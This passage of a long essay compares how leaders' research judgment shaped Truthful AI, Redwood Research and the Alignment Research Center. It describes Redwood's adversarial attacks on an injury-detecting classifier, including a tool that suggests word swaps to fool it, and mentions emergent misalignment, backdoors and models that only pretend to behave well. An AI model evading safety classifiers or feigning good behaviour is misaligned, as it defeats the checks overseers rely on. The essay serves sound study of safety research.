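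His supervision is fairly light. The MATS page for his group offers one to two hours of individual meetings a week, with Betley as a second mentor. *Tips on Empirical Research Slides* gives the best description of such meetings. James Chua, who works under Evans, wrote it with John Hughes, who works under Perez, so the advice reflects both leads. The researcher uses the first slide to remind the mentor what the project is about, because the mentor has several others to follow. The mentor asks for sanity checks, comparisons and extensions if an experiment worked, and helps find out why if it failed. The researcher shows the exact prompts and the error bars, so that others can criticise the experiment as well as its conclusion, and ends by proposing what to do next.

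In this arrangement, the mentor corrects the junior researcher's proposals. This relies less on one person's judgment than having a lead hand out tasks, and it may work better when the lead has only an hour or two a week for each project. Chua and Hughes expect the mentor to try to repair a failed experiment, but they give no rule for when to abandon a project. The group doesn't seem to have abandoned ideas very firmly, since the insecure-code experiment sat in a backlog and Betley could pick it up again when he had time.

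Chua and Hughes also advise showing draft slides to a friend who has the same mentor, because that friend can better guess what the mentor will ask. This is modest evidence that people who work under one lead learn to anticipate that lead's judgment, which is a premise of the argument for relying on one person's research taste.

A group with one lead still spends time on coordination, however, because its members have to report to the lead, even if they have nobody to negotiate with. Chua at first spent one or two days on a set of slides and later about half a day, which is a tenth of the working week if the meeting is weekly. Careful research would have taken some of this time anyway, since making the slides showed Chua where an experiment needed more samples or another comparison.

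### Evans's judgment or something else

One rival explanation is that Evans attracts good collaborators who supply the key observations. The authorship of the table's six papers from January to August 2025 can't rule this out. Nineteen people wrote them. Evans is on all six, but Betley is on five and Chua on four, so a reader who knew nothing else might credit the run to Betley.

Among the earlier papers, Evans is the only author that *The Reversal Curse* shares with either *Emergent Misalignment* or TruthfulQA. Three different teams produced well-known results under his supervision, which is the best evidence that he contributes something lasting. That contribution could be skill at choosing people rather than problems. A well-known mentor can also pick from stronger applicants, and that advantage grows with each success.

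Quick, inexpensive experiments may also have contributed to the run of findings. Evans and Betley both chose OpenAI's fine-tuning service partly because it is convenient and lets them try many versions of an experiment, and OpenAI gave free computing credits for the work in *Nature*. Results came quickly, so a bad choice wasted little time. Timing also mattered, because emergent misalignment is nearly absent in weaker models, affects about 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions, and rises to about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1. Anyone who trained the strongest available models in late 2024 therefore had a chance to find it that hardly existed two years earlier. Perez urges collaborators to experiment with every new generation of models for this reason.

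Many groups had the same tools, though, and also moved quickly once they knew what to look for. By June 2025 a team at Imperial College London had trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and got malicious answers 40 per cent of the time. OpenAI published its own study the same month. Cheap fine-tuning helps explain why the follow-up was fast everywhere, but it explains less well why Truthful AI made the first observation. Luck may be part of the reason, and Betley worries that other people have come close to similar findings and missed them.

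Another problem is that nobody writes about the groups that have one leader and few results. Suppose that 40 such groups each have a one-in-twenty chance of a striking finding in any year. In 87 per cent of years, at least one will succeed, and people will cite it as proof that the arrangement works. A run of successes is harder to attribute to chance. If each year is independent, the chance that any of the 40 succeeds three years in a row is only about 0.5 per cent. But in practice a first success brings money, applicants and obvious follow-up questions, which make the next one more likely whoever is in charge.

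Testing Evans's judgment directly would be fairly easy because his group's experiments are cheap. Before a new round of work, he and each of his colleagues could privately rank twenty proposals, and the group could run a small version of all twenty. Outside researchers who hadn't seen the rankings would then judge the results. If Evans's favourites did clearly better than both his colleagues' favourites and proposals drawn at random, his taste would deserve credit for the group's success. If everyone's favourites did about equally well, that success would more likely be due to the group's tools or general subject.

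Fellowships could run a second test by randomly assigning some applicants to mentors, with the same computing budget, and comparing what they produce. Looking at what Evans's 39 former and current mentees achieve without him would be easier but less conclusive, since many have moved to large companies with far more resources. The simplest improvement would be to record in contribution notes who proposed the question as well as who ran the experiments.

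## Redwood Research: a direction its leaders later judged mistaken

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is a useful comparison to Truthful AI because its leaders have said openly that they chose the wrong direction. Between mid-2021 and early 2023, Redwood first tried to build a text filter that nobody could make fail, then put much of its effort into interpretability. Its leaders now think they should have skipped interpretability and thought harder about what an overall plan for safe AI would need.

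A small group shared the decisions at Redwood, rather than a single lead. Nate Thomas was chief executive and Buck Shlegeris was chief technology officer. Thomas sat on the board with Paul Christiano, who ran another safety organisation, the Alignment Research Center, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder. Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who arrived around the end of 2021 and later became one of the leaders, discussed this history in January 2026 in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Greenblatt recalled that Thomas and Shlegeris made most of the hiring decisions until about early 2023.

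Christiano's influence on Redwood went well beyond his seat on the board. He suggested its first project, as Shlegeris acknowledged in *Redwood Research's current project* (2021), and gave a lot of advice on it. Shlegeris also says that he and Greenblatt learned much of how they think about AI safety from reading Christiano's old blog posts and talking to him. In October 2021, Redwood planned to collect ideas from researchers across the field and hire people to carry them out, so outsiders would supply much of the judgment about what was worth doing. MATS later classed both Christiano and Shlegeris as Connectors.

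### A filter for fan fiction

The first project began in August 2021 with six full-time technical staff. A language model generated a fourth sentence for a story from the first three, and a second model, the classifier, rejected the new sentence if it seemed to describe a physical injury. Injuries stood in for things that a powerful AI system must never do, such as deceiving its creators. Redwood wanted the classifier to be so reliable that nobody could find a story that got an injury past it.

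The method was adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that fool a model and then training it on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, describe three rounds of attack. First, contractors wrote passages by hand that contained an injury but that the classifier rated as harmless. OpenAI's GPT-3 then generated thousands of paraphrases of these passages. In the third round, contractors used an editing tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its injury score. The team trained a new classifier after each round.

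| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fool the classifier by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the editing tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Attackers needed about twice as long as before, although the estimate of 44 minutes could be anywhere from 31 to 67. The filter had little effect on the quality of the writing, since raters preferred its sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4 per cent of the time. But a contractor with the tool could still beat the final classifier in under half an hour, which was far from the original aim.

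Redwood's first announcement made the project sound more successful than it was. One commenter asked whether it had worked at all, since it had only doubled the effort attackers needed. Others complained too, and Shlegeris found Karnofsky's criticism the most helpful. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022), Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, posting as dmz, conceded that the tone had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of its target. Thomas had meanwhile spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of describing an injury.

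Ziegler attributed the failure largely to how the team ran the project. The contractors had instructions to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly submitted borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on blatant ones. The team updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. Many mistakes also came from a small model failing to understand a sentence, which has little to do with a capable system choosing to cause harm. Ziegler therefore didn't think the project had shown that adversarial training can't work. After a year, Redwood had a disappointing result and little evidence about whether the direction was a good one.

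Shlegeris now wishes Redwood had expected to do badly at its first machine learning paper and had started with a project of about a month. He also admits that he felt pressure to look strong because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff. Redwood's choice of problem now looks better than its work on it. Anthropic later built classifiers for a similar purpose, to stop people from tricking its models into giving dangerous answers, but Ethan Perez told Shlegeris that Redwood's paper had mostly not influenced that work.

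### The turn to interpretability

In late 2021, long before these results were in, the leaders decided that the injury project had gone pretty well. They kept some of the staff on it and moved others to interpretability. Anthropic had shown them unpublished work in the field, and Christiano thought it a reasonable direction and suggested some starting points. Shlegeris also had a more personal reason, because he believed interpretability would suit someone good at mathematics and at inventing concepts. He now regrets choosing on that basis more than any other part of the decision, because a different skill turned out to matter most.

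Redwood's best-known result from this period explains how a language model completes one kind of sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, unfinished sentences that mention two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives somebody a drink, and the model has to supply the missing name. The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the other one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences.

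The researchers attributed most of this ability to a circuit, a set of connected parts, made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. An attention head is a component that moves information from one word's position to another's. The circuit has three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Others use this signal to reduce the attention that the last group pays to "John".
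3. The last group copies the name that still has its attention, "Mary", to the output.

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's answer. They replaced the signal from one head at a time with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and checked whether the preference for "Mary" shrank. They then tested whether the circuit performed as well as the full model, whether it left out any part that contributed, and whether it included parts that did nothing. The circuit beat a simpler proposal but failed the hardest tests. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads that had been idle began copying it, so removing a part can make it look less important than it is.

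Shlegeris says that Wang came up with the paper, and describes his own contribution as telling Wang to find the biggest circuit ever. Other researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because its results could be compared with earlier findings about the circuit. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts but credits Anthropic with the work.

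### How causal scrubbing changed the leaders' minds

An explanation can identify real parts of a mechanism and still leave out most of it. Redwood developed causal scrubbing, in some collaboration with the Alignment Research Center, to measure how much of a mechanism an explanation accounts for. *What is Redwood Research's agenda?* outlines the method, which starts from the parts of the model that should make no difference if the explanation is right. The researchers replace the activity of those parts with activity recorded on other inputs and check whether the model still behaves as before.

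Suppose an explanation says that one group of heads does nothing except detect a repeated name. Its activity on the sentence about Mary and John should then be interchangeable with its activity on any sentence that repeats a name in the same place. Heads that the explanation calls irrelevant can take their activity from a random sentence. The experimenter makes all these swaps together and measures the model's loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. One way to turn the result into a score is

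score = (scrambled loss − scrubbed loss) / (scrambled loss − normal loss)

where the scrambled loss comes from a model in which the activity no longer matches the sentence at all. If the normal loss is 2.0, the scrambled loss 4.0 and the scrubbed loss 3.4, the explanation scores 0.6/2.0, or 30 per cent. The heads it names may well do what it claims, but most of the model's performance depends on something it leaves out.

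In late 2022, Redwood applied the method to explanations that researchers had proposed over several years. Shlegeris gives no figures but recalls that the scores were unimpressive and shook the leaders, who had believed that many of the explanations were good. The field's usual experiments could not have revealed the problem so clearly. Disabling part of a model and seeing it get worse shows that the part matters, but not how much of the behaviour the part explains.

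Greenblatt reached a similar view in a different way. He tried to explain how very small models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word, because that choice makes up a relatively large share of their prediction errors. He found many overlapping rules of thumb, each slightly correcting the others, and he could reproduce their combined effect only by training another model. Greenblatt thinks the field's successes look better than they are because researchers pick behaviours that are easy to explain. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose their task partly because a simple procedure solves it. Most of Greenblatt's own work was never published, so other researchers couldn't check it or learn from it.

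Shlegeris remembers the turning point as a week in December 2022, when the participants in Redwood's interpretability training programme were on holiday. He walked around the empty classroom wondering whether interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He and Greenblatt also asked which safety problems could be solved only by understanding a model's internals, and they could think of an easier method for nearly every one. When Redwood then tried to detect hidden triggers in models, simple methods worked better than sophisticated ones.

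Greenblatt says that he and Shlegeris were already much more pessimistic before the training programme began. Redwood's later critics estimated that the programme brought in 30 to 50 junior people. The leaders' private doubts therefore came too late, or were too weak, to stop Redwood from bringing dozens of newcomers into a direction it was about to abandon.

### What the leaders think they got wrong

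Greenblatt was the first to suggest in the podcast that Redwood shouldn't have worked on interpretability, though he added that he had no strong view. Shlegeris was firmer, saying that "what we should have done is not do interpretability, basically". He thought Redwood's real strength was thinking about how AI development might go and what a company with limited time and resources should do about it. He had been giving talks on that subject since 2021 but had never used that thinking to choose projects. Ambitious interpretability made little use of this strength, because a complete understanding of a model would remove most of the difficult trade-offs.

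Greenblatt puts more of the blame on how the work was done. He thinks he and his colleagues had poor instincts about when to give up and how to get a first version working, and that they spent too long building methods and infrastructure. He distinguishes these problems from bad taste about which questions were exciting. In the terms used earlier, Shlegeris mainly describes a failure of strategic taste, and Greenblatt a failure of tactical taste.

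The difference matters because a tactical failure could have been fixed without leaving the field. Shlegeris partly accepts this. He says that if Redwood was going to study models' internals, it should have acted like a biologist with the first microscope and run the simplest untried experiments, such as copying a model's internal activity from one prompt into another. The leaders could also see at least one good alternative while they were still working on interpretability. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had discussed building models with deliberately bad traits in order to study them, and Shlegeris had said at the time that Redwood might be making a mistake by leaving that to others.

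Shlegeris and Greenblatt are judging the 2022 work in hindsight, after three years in which other work went better for them, and nobody can check how a different choice would have turned out. Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and now avoids ambitious research too much. Later in 2023, Redwood began working on how to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Two or three people finished its first paper on this in about four months, which Shlegeris attributes partly to luck.

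### The critique of 2023

In March 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood. They counted about $14 million in funding for its own work and found the published research underwhelming for that amount. They thought the leaders had too little experience in machine learning, had changed direction twice, eliminating many jobs, and had expanded each project before consulting enough experienced researchers. They argued that the injury filter's failure was unsurprising because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make models resistant to this kind of attack.

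Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood and was an author of the paper on indirect objects, replied that any ambitious project that fails looks obviously doomed in hindsight. Colleagues had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He said a typical machine learning researcher would have called the injury filter infeasible, but he himself wouldn't have dropped it for that reason. The survey results from Owain Evans's group support him, since alignment researchers had also expected most of *Connecting the Dots* to fail.

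Steinhardt thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but executed the project poorly. Redwood had taken on two hard goals at once, a filter that withstood any possible input and a definition of failure that only people could apply. After the paper, the team tried simpler versions for several months before giving up, when one or two months should have been enough. Some of the delay came from not knowing the literature, and the team once spent a few weeks on what turned out to be a standard problem. The critics accepted that the problem was worth choosing. Steinhardt had a stake in the project, but his account included failings that the critics hadn't known about.

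Thomas also replied, saying that the most important mistake was growing too quickly. Redwood had set out to double its technical staff every six months, and it reached about 20 people, counting interns, by mid-2022. He rejected the charge that the team had ignored earlier research, saying that it had reviewed the literature and talked to experts before starting. He also considered causal scrubbing a much more important result than the circuit paper the critics had singled out for praise.

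### Who noticed first

Others saw some of these mistakes before Redwood's leaders did. Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, had told Thomas several times that Redwood was growing too fast. Thomas went ahead because he feared that waiting for a clearer research plan would slow down learning. Although one of the two critics sat on Redwood's board, their warnings had no effect until the harm was done. Readers also noticed the inflated claims about the filter, and in that case Redwood publicly corrected itself within months.

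In the leaders' account, the earliest doubts about interpretability came from inside Redwood. The critics of 2023 wrote after Redwood had begun to move away from the field, and they objected to the scale and supervision of its projects, not to the field itself. The leaders changed their minds because of a test Redwood had built and the results of Greenblatt, then a fairly recent arrival. This counts in favour of the circle, since its members looked for evidence against their own direction and believed it when they found it.

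Most of the other staff were probably in a poor position to object. Several who were keen on interpretability left when Redwood lost interest in it, which suggests that the subject was part of why they had stayed. People who stay partly for a subject won't often tell their leaders that it is a mistake. The circle's advisers weren't fully independent either, since Christiano had helped shape both the first project and the leaders' general views.

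Shlegeris thinks another strong researcher might have helped. Perez and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind both came fairly close to joining, and Shlegeris believes Perez would have pushed for smaller projects with quicker results. Greenblatt doubts it, because Perez in 2022 had not yet learned everything he knows now and would have had to be very opinionated to change the organisation's course.

### Reversing quickly, and who pays for it

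Shlegeris and Greenblatt changed course quickly once they had decided to. A department with ten independent researchers might have argued about the causal scrubbing scores for a year, and some of them would probably have carried on anyway. Greenblatt also thinks projects generally move faster when very few people own them, because people in larger groups spend time waiting for each other. Shlegeris partly disagreed, pointing out that Redwood had gained a lot from people working in parallel.

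But the quick reversal came after about a year of work on interpretability. In the earlier calculation, consulting two colleagues was worthwhile even for an unusually good lead if a bad choice could go unnoticed for about 84 working days. Redwood took roughly 250 to recognize its mistake. A longer argument in late 2021 would have been worth the comparatively little time it took, provided that it included people who didn't already share the circle's views.

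Redwood's leaders were also willing to reverse partly because of temperament. Shlegeris says that he and Greenblatt tend to set a goal and stay annoyed if they miss it, whereas other researchers are readier to settle for a different success. Concentrated control lets a lead's change of mind take effect quickly but doesn't make it more likely. A lead with equal control and more attachment to the original idea could have kept Redwood on interpretability for years.

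The staff bore many of the consequences. Redwood shrank through 2023. Some people left because they preferred the old direction, and others because the leaders no longer saw a good place for them. Redwood had four full-time staff when it wrote the first paper of the new programme. The leaders then seriously considered closing it and joining AI companies, where they thought they could put their ideas into practice more effectively. Greenblatt recalls that when employees asked how secure their jobs were, the answer was "Not at all. Who knows?"

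They decided to keep Redwood going, but the uncertainty had made them less eager to hire and other people less eager to join. For a time Shlegeris and Greenblatt were the only researchers left. By January 2026 Redwood had grown back to 12 full-time employees. Drawing on the experience, Shlegeris advised working out what an organisation should be good at before hiring many people to do it.

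## The Alignment Research Center: a founder who left and came back

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that develops mathematical methods for predicting what neural networks will do. Its founder, Paul Christiano, who had suggested Redwood's first project, left for a little over two years and then came back to run it. Redwood's leaders, by contrast, stayed in charge when they changed their minds about what to work on. In November 2025, one of ARC's researchers wrote that it was progressing faster than at any time since 2022, although one would expect a small team whose abstract agenda came largely from Christiano to slow down badly without him.

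### When Christiano was there

Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI for four years when he founded ARC. EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* dates his announcement to 27 April 2021. Almost three years later, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024), the US Department of Commerce hired him to design and run tests of advanced AI models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher with a doctorate in set theory, led ARC while Christiano was away.

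Christiano probably returned to ARC between late May and late July 2026, though records of its team page conflict. A search listing dates a version naming him as executive director to 23 December 2025, but a copy from May 2026 contradicts it. The listing is almost certainly wrong, since MATS's *Jacob Hilton* still listed Hilton as executive director that month. By 22 July 2026, Christiano was calling himself executive director on his own website.

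| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Christiano announces ARC |
| January 2024 | ARC pauses hiring |
| April 2024 | Christiano becomes head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| November 2025 | Eric Neyman reports ARC's fastest progress since 2022 |
| December 2025 | MATS lists Hilton as ARC's executive director |
| May 2026 | ARC's method for random networks appears as a paper |
| By 22 July 2026 | Christiano is executive director again |
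| September 2026 | Christiano joins the board of OpenAI's nonprofit |

Christiano never entirely stopped contributing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a post on joint work by him and five other researchers, and his name was on it by 25 May 2026. The post's place in ARC's list suggests that it came out after November 2025, when he was still in government. It doesn't describe his part in the work. When a colleague answered criticism of the agenda in 2025, he also described what Christiano still believed about it, so the two had probably kept in touch. ARC's experience is therefore a test of what happens when a lead gives up daily control but keeps helping from outside, which is a milder loss than a complete departure.

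### Predicting a network without running it

ARC's first well-known problem was how to get a model to report information that its output would otherwise hide. If a burglar tampers with a security camera, a model that predicts the footage may predict a normal scene even though it has, in some sense, detected that the footage is false. Since 2025 the team has concentrated on a more measurable problem, estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic.

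Suppose that a slow but reliable checking system can look at any output and decide whether it is a catastrophe. The obvious method is to run the model on random inputs and count. If catastrophes have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, it takes about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. But suppose the checking system raises the alarm only when three separate conditions hold, that each of them holds on one input in a million, and that they are independent. Then the probability of a catastrophe is

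10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

and a million samples for each condition, about three million in all, are enough for a rough estimate. With a hundred million samples per condition, each probability would be uncertain by about 10 per cent and their product by about 17 per cent.

This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden cause produces all three, catastrophes could happen once in a million runs, a trillion times as often as estimated. So the method needs a correct account of the model's structure, and a deceptive model may have a structure that links the conditions. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a visitor with a background in statistical physics, compares the approach to certifying a bridge. Engineers calculate from physical causes how likely the bridge is to fail, rather than relying on the fact that bridges seldom fall down.

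ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from structure and never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, though the team has no formal definition. Mike Winer, a physicist at ARC, gives an example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, a little over a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score.

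Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 600 with an even count and 400 with an odd one. Sampling gives an average of (600 − 400)/1,000, or 0.2. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that either score is equally likely and that one number's score reveals nothing about another's. The 1,000 checked numbers add 200 to the total and the remaining billion should add nothing on average, so the estimate is 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002. This estimate could be very wrong if the presumption is false. ARC is betting that whenever such a presumption fails, it fails for a reason that can be stated fairly briefly and used to correct the estimate.

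For a neural network, that statement would probably be about as long as the network's list of parameters, and no human would need to understand it. This differs greatly from Redwood's work on circuits, which aimed at explanations that people could read.

The team's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, sets a standard for these estimators. Let *M*(*c*, *x*) be a network's output when *c* is a question about it and *x* is a random input. An estimator *G* receives the network's parameters, an explanation of them and the question. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, where ε is the precision required, and it has to satisfy

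average over *c* of (*G* − true mean)² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of the variance of *M*

The right-hand side is the error that sampling would achieve in the same time, because the average of 1/ε² samples has a squared error of ε² times the variance. An earlier version of the principle left out *c*, so the explanation could simply state the answer. Including *c* prevents this, because a short explanation can't contain the answers to every possible question.

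Matching sampling is a modest goal, but an estimator that never does worse than sampling on any network should do much better on highly structured ones, such as trained networks. ARC hopes to use such an estimator to calculate how likely a trained network's rarest failures are, and then train the network until that estimate is acceptably low.

So far the team has met its standard mainly for untrained networks with random parameters. Its method, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants, which are statistics such as means, variances and correlations among several quantities at once. The estimator starts with the cumulants of the inputs, calculates those of the first layer's outputs, and continues layer by layer. In the simplest case, one artificial neuron passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If its input follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is 1/√(2π),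 or about 0.40, which can be calculated without running the neuron on any inputs. Sampling would need about 3,400 inputs to estimate this average with a standard error of 0.01.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends this to whole networks. Its guarantee holds on average over random parameters as the layers become infinitely wide, so it doesn't cover any particular trained model. Christiano has said that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own satisfaction.

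### What happened while he was away

In an update dated 18 November 2025 in LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center*, Neyman, then a researcher at ARC, wrote that the team was making conceptual and theoretical progress at the fastest pace he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. He attributed most of it to the team's new, more specific goal of outperforming random sampling. ARC had previously wanted good estimates of mathematical quantities but had no agreed standard for what counted as good.

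In its first three years, the team published its work on hidden knowledge and, in 2022, introduced cumulant propagation. During the same period, a separate group at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities before becoming the independent evaluator METR. After Christiano left, ARC released a paper on backdoors, which are hidden triggers in a model, and another on estimating low probabilities, in which the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. The results that Neyman was pleased about came later. By November 2025, the team had solved a geometrical estimation problem and several related ones, believed it had an algorithm and a proof for random networks, and had made partial progress on networks with one trained layer.

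Christiano was away for most of 2024 and all of 2025, and Neyman singled out only 2025. If his absence had made ARC faster, there would probably have been some sign of it in 2024. The new goal fits the timing better and offers a plausible mechanism, because researchers can now test a proposed estimator by comparing it with sampling. Under the old goal, judging whether an idea was promising required a good overall grasp of the agenda, which few people had.

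Winer describes a similar change. Work on new kinds of network is now easy to divide up, and ARC can hand pieces to academics who know a particular class of functions well. It has also started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks. The visitor of December 2025 spent two weeks there, got small problems that suited his training, and found them "astonishingly concrete". He thought ARC ran much like a university computer science group, with individual projects and regular meetings about obstacles. A well-posed problem seems to have let ARC use talented people who did not share Christiano's research taste.

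However, neither Neyman nor Winer says who proposed the goal. If Christiano proposed it while working in government, then the absent lead was still making the most important strategic decision, and his team carried it out well without daily supervision. If Hilton, Neyman or someone else who had stayed proposed it, then people other than the founder had become able to set the team's direction. The two possibilities have nearly opposite implications for a team that is about to lose its lead.

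Christiano's earlier work also makes it hard to give his successors sole credit. Winer traces the new principle to much older ideas at ARC about estimation without proof, and the method for random networks came from the 2022 paper. A lead can leave behind enough half-developed ideas to keep a team busy for years, and the departure would then harm the team's research only when those ideas ran out. Two years may be too short to see this in theoretical work.

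Neyman's comparison is also one insider's impression, in a post that invited job applications. Better AI tools may have contributed to the pace too, since ARC's researchers now rely on them heavily.

Staff numbers are also inconclusive. ARC paused hiring three months before the announcement of Christiano's new job, so his departure can't simply have caused the pause. It later brought people in as visiting researchers for ten-week trials, with full-time jobs for those who fitted in. In September 2026 ARC listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton, and one person in operations. Neyman and Mark Xu, who with Christiano had done the most thinking about the overall plan, weren't among them. Their absence makes Christiano's understanding of the plan more important to ARC than it was when he left.

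### Fifteen months of asking whether it was impossible

David Matolcsi, a mathematician, joined ARC in October 2023 and left in January 2025. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he admits that he doubted the agenda from the beginning. He told himself that either his colleagues would convince him or he would show that it couldn't work and free them to do something else. He spent most of his time asking Christiano and Xu variations of three questions.

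Matolcsi asked how ARC could calculate very small probabilities in a real model, such as the chance that ChatGPT writes a particular word after a hundred words of reasoning. The reply was that ARC only had to know the probability as well as the model did, but Matolcsi couldn't explain what that meant. He also asked about ARC's plan to raise an alarm whenever a model got a good result for an unusual reason, since any unfamiliar situation might set it off. His last question was what kind of mathematical object an explanation was, and how it could account for everything a model does.

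Christiano and Xu always answered Matolcsi kindly, and their answers sounded convincing, but when he went back to his room and thought them through, he couldn't reconstruct them. After about half a year the arguments were going in circles. Two months later, visiting friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his work. He stayed another seven months, largely, he says, because he feared that a mathematician who was bad at coding would find nothing else to do in AI safety.

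After leaving, he published his objections at length. Many of them concerned facts that a model absorbs from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and analyzing the model won't reveal a deeper reason. But if ARC accepted such answers too freely, it could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, and miss a model that was only pretending. Demanding deeper explanations could also go too far. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon circles the Earth without connecting the two, and an algorithm that looked for the best explanation might waste its effort rediscovering gravity.

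ARC handled this criticism well. It supported Matolcsi in writing the posts and then announced them on its own website. One colleague disputed his claim that he might have missed something basic, saying the disagreement lay several layers deep, but took no position on whether the objections were fatal. Another colleague initially thought ARC could get useful results without dealing with facts learned from data, but after talking to others conceded that no realistic application to alignment could avoid them.

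By 2026 ARC had better answers to some of Matolcsi's questions. The sampling standard replaces the vague requirement to know as much as the model does. Christiano says ARC no longer plans to treat some logical facts as inexplicable. It now expects to explain everything inside a purely computational system, such as why losing a queen makes a chess program less likely to win, and to treat only the outside data as given. He considers this approach bolder and easier to prove wrong. Matolcsi replied that he no longer followed the work closely enough to judge.

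His question about false alarms is still open. Winer can't describe how the alarm for unusual reasons would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues still think it's possible. He also admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and passing it to an estimator, and he would consider continued failure to do so "a huge red flag". Outside readers have objected that even a perfect account of a model's computation wouldn't define what people want from it, and Winer calls that the most neglected part of the agenda.

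Matolcsi objected for over a year, to colleagues who listened, but it changed very little because neither side could produce evidence that would settle the argument. This differs from the usual worry about a dominant lead, which is that nobody will object. He still can't tell whether he failed to understand sound answers or whether "people who are smarter and better at arguments" had deluded themselves. Redwood had acted on doubts about interpretability after its explanations scored low on a test. ARC had nothing comparable until it adopted the sampling standard, around or soon after the time Matolcsi left. There is no sign that his objections prompted the change.

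His account also shows how hard Christiano's judgment was to pass on. Soon after joining, Matolcsi volunteered to write public descriptions of the agenda. He kept putting it off because he could never present the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, and he blames this for much of ARC's silence about its plans. If a mathematician with daily access to both couldn't do it in fifteen months, their understanding was either largely tacit or partly mistaken, and an outsider could hardly tell which. By contrast, the visitor in late 2025 could explain the new version after two weeks, although he didn't have to defend it against every objection.

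### The terms of the return

Christiano set out his reasons in *Returning to ARC*. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considers ARC the most promising single backup. ARC's agenda assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less likely than not. ARC needs the second assumption to hold if its search is to keep up with the training of a large model.

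He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. If that reduction came entirely from the cases where ARC succeeds, success would have to lower the risk by about four percentage points, from 20 to 16 per cent.

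These are one person's guesses about his own project, and nobody can check them directly. He also says, more usefully, that if the agenda fails, there is a good chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months. That would be a short wait for theoretical research with such large aims, but it is still about 125 to 250 working days. In the earlier calculation, even an unusually good lead gains from a vote with two colleagues when the wait is 84 working days. Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research and is the most obvious person to provide that check. The three board members are Christiano, Ben Hoskin and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, whose thinking about AI safety owes a good deal to Christiano.

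ARC is also hiring a chief of staff to manage everything except research direction, including recruitment, fundraising, communication and the operations staff. This is an unusually pure case of concentrated taste, because the lead hands over most of a director's other work to focus on deciding what the team should do. A second new hire, an engineer, would automate as much of the research as possible, so the team would need fewer people to carry out those decisions.

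Even so, Christiano will not give ARC all his time. He works one day a week for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the institute he joined in 2024, and also advises AI developers. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of losing control of AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three, which helps to explain why he took on a demanding role so soon after his return. He has promised to make ARC his main focus for six months and has said he may do more advising later. ARC may therefore have to manage without him again, possibly before it knows whether the agenda works.

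The clearest early test is AlgZoo, a set of small trained networks that ARC assembled as practice problems. One of them has only 432 parameters. Christiano says explaining these networks would be a huge milestone, and that ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

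## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: judgment that was hard to hand on

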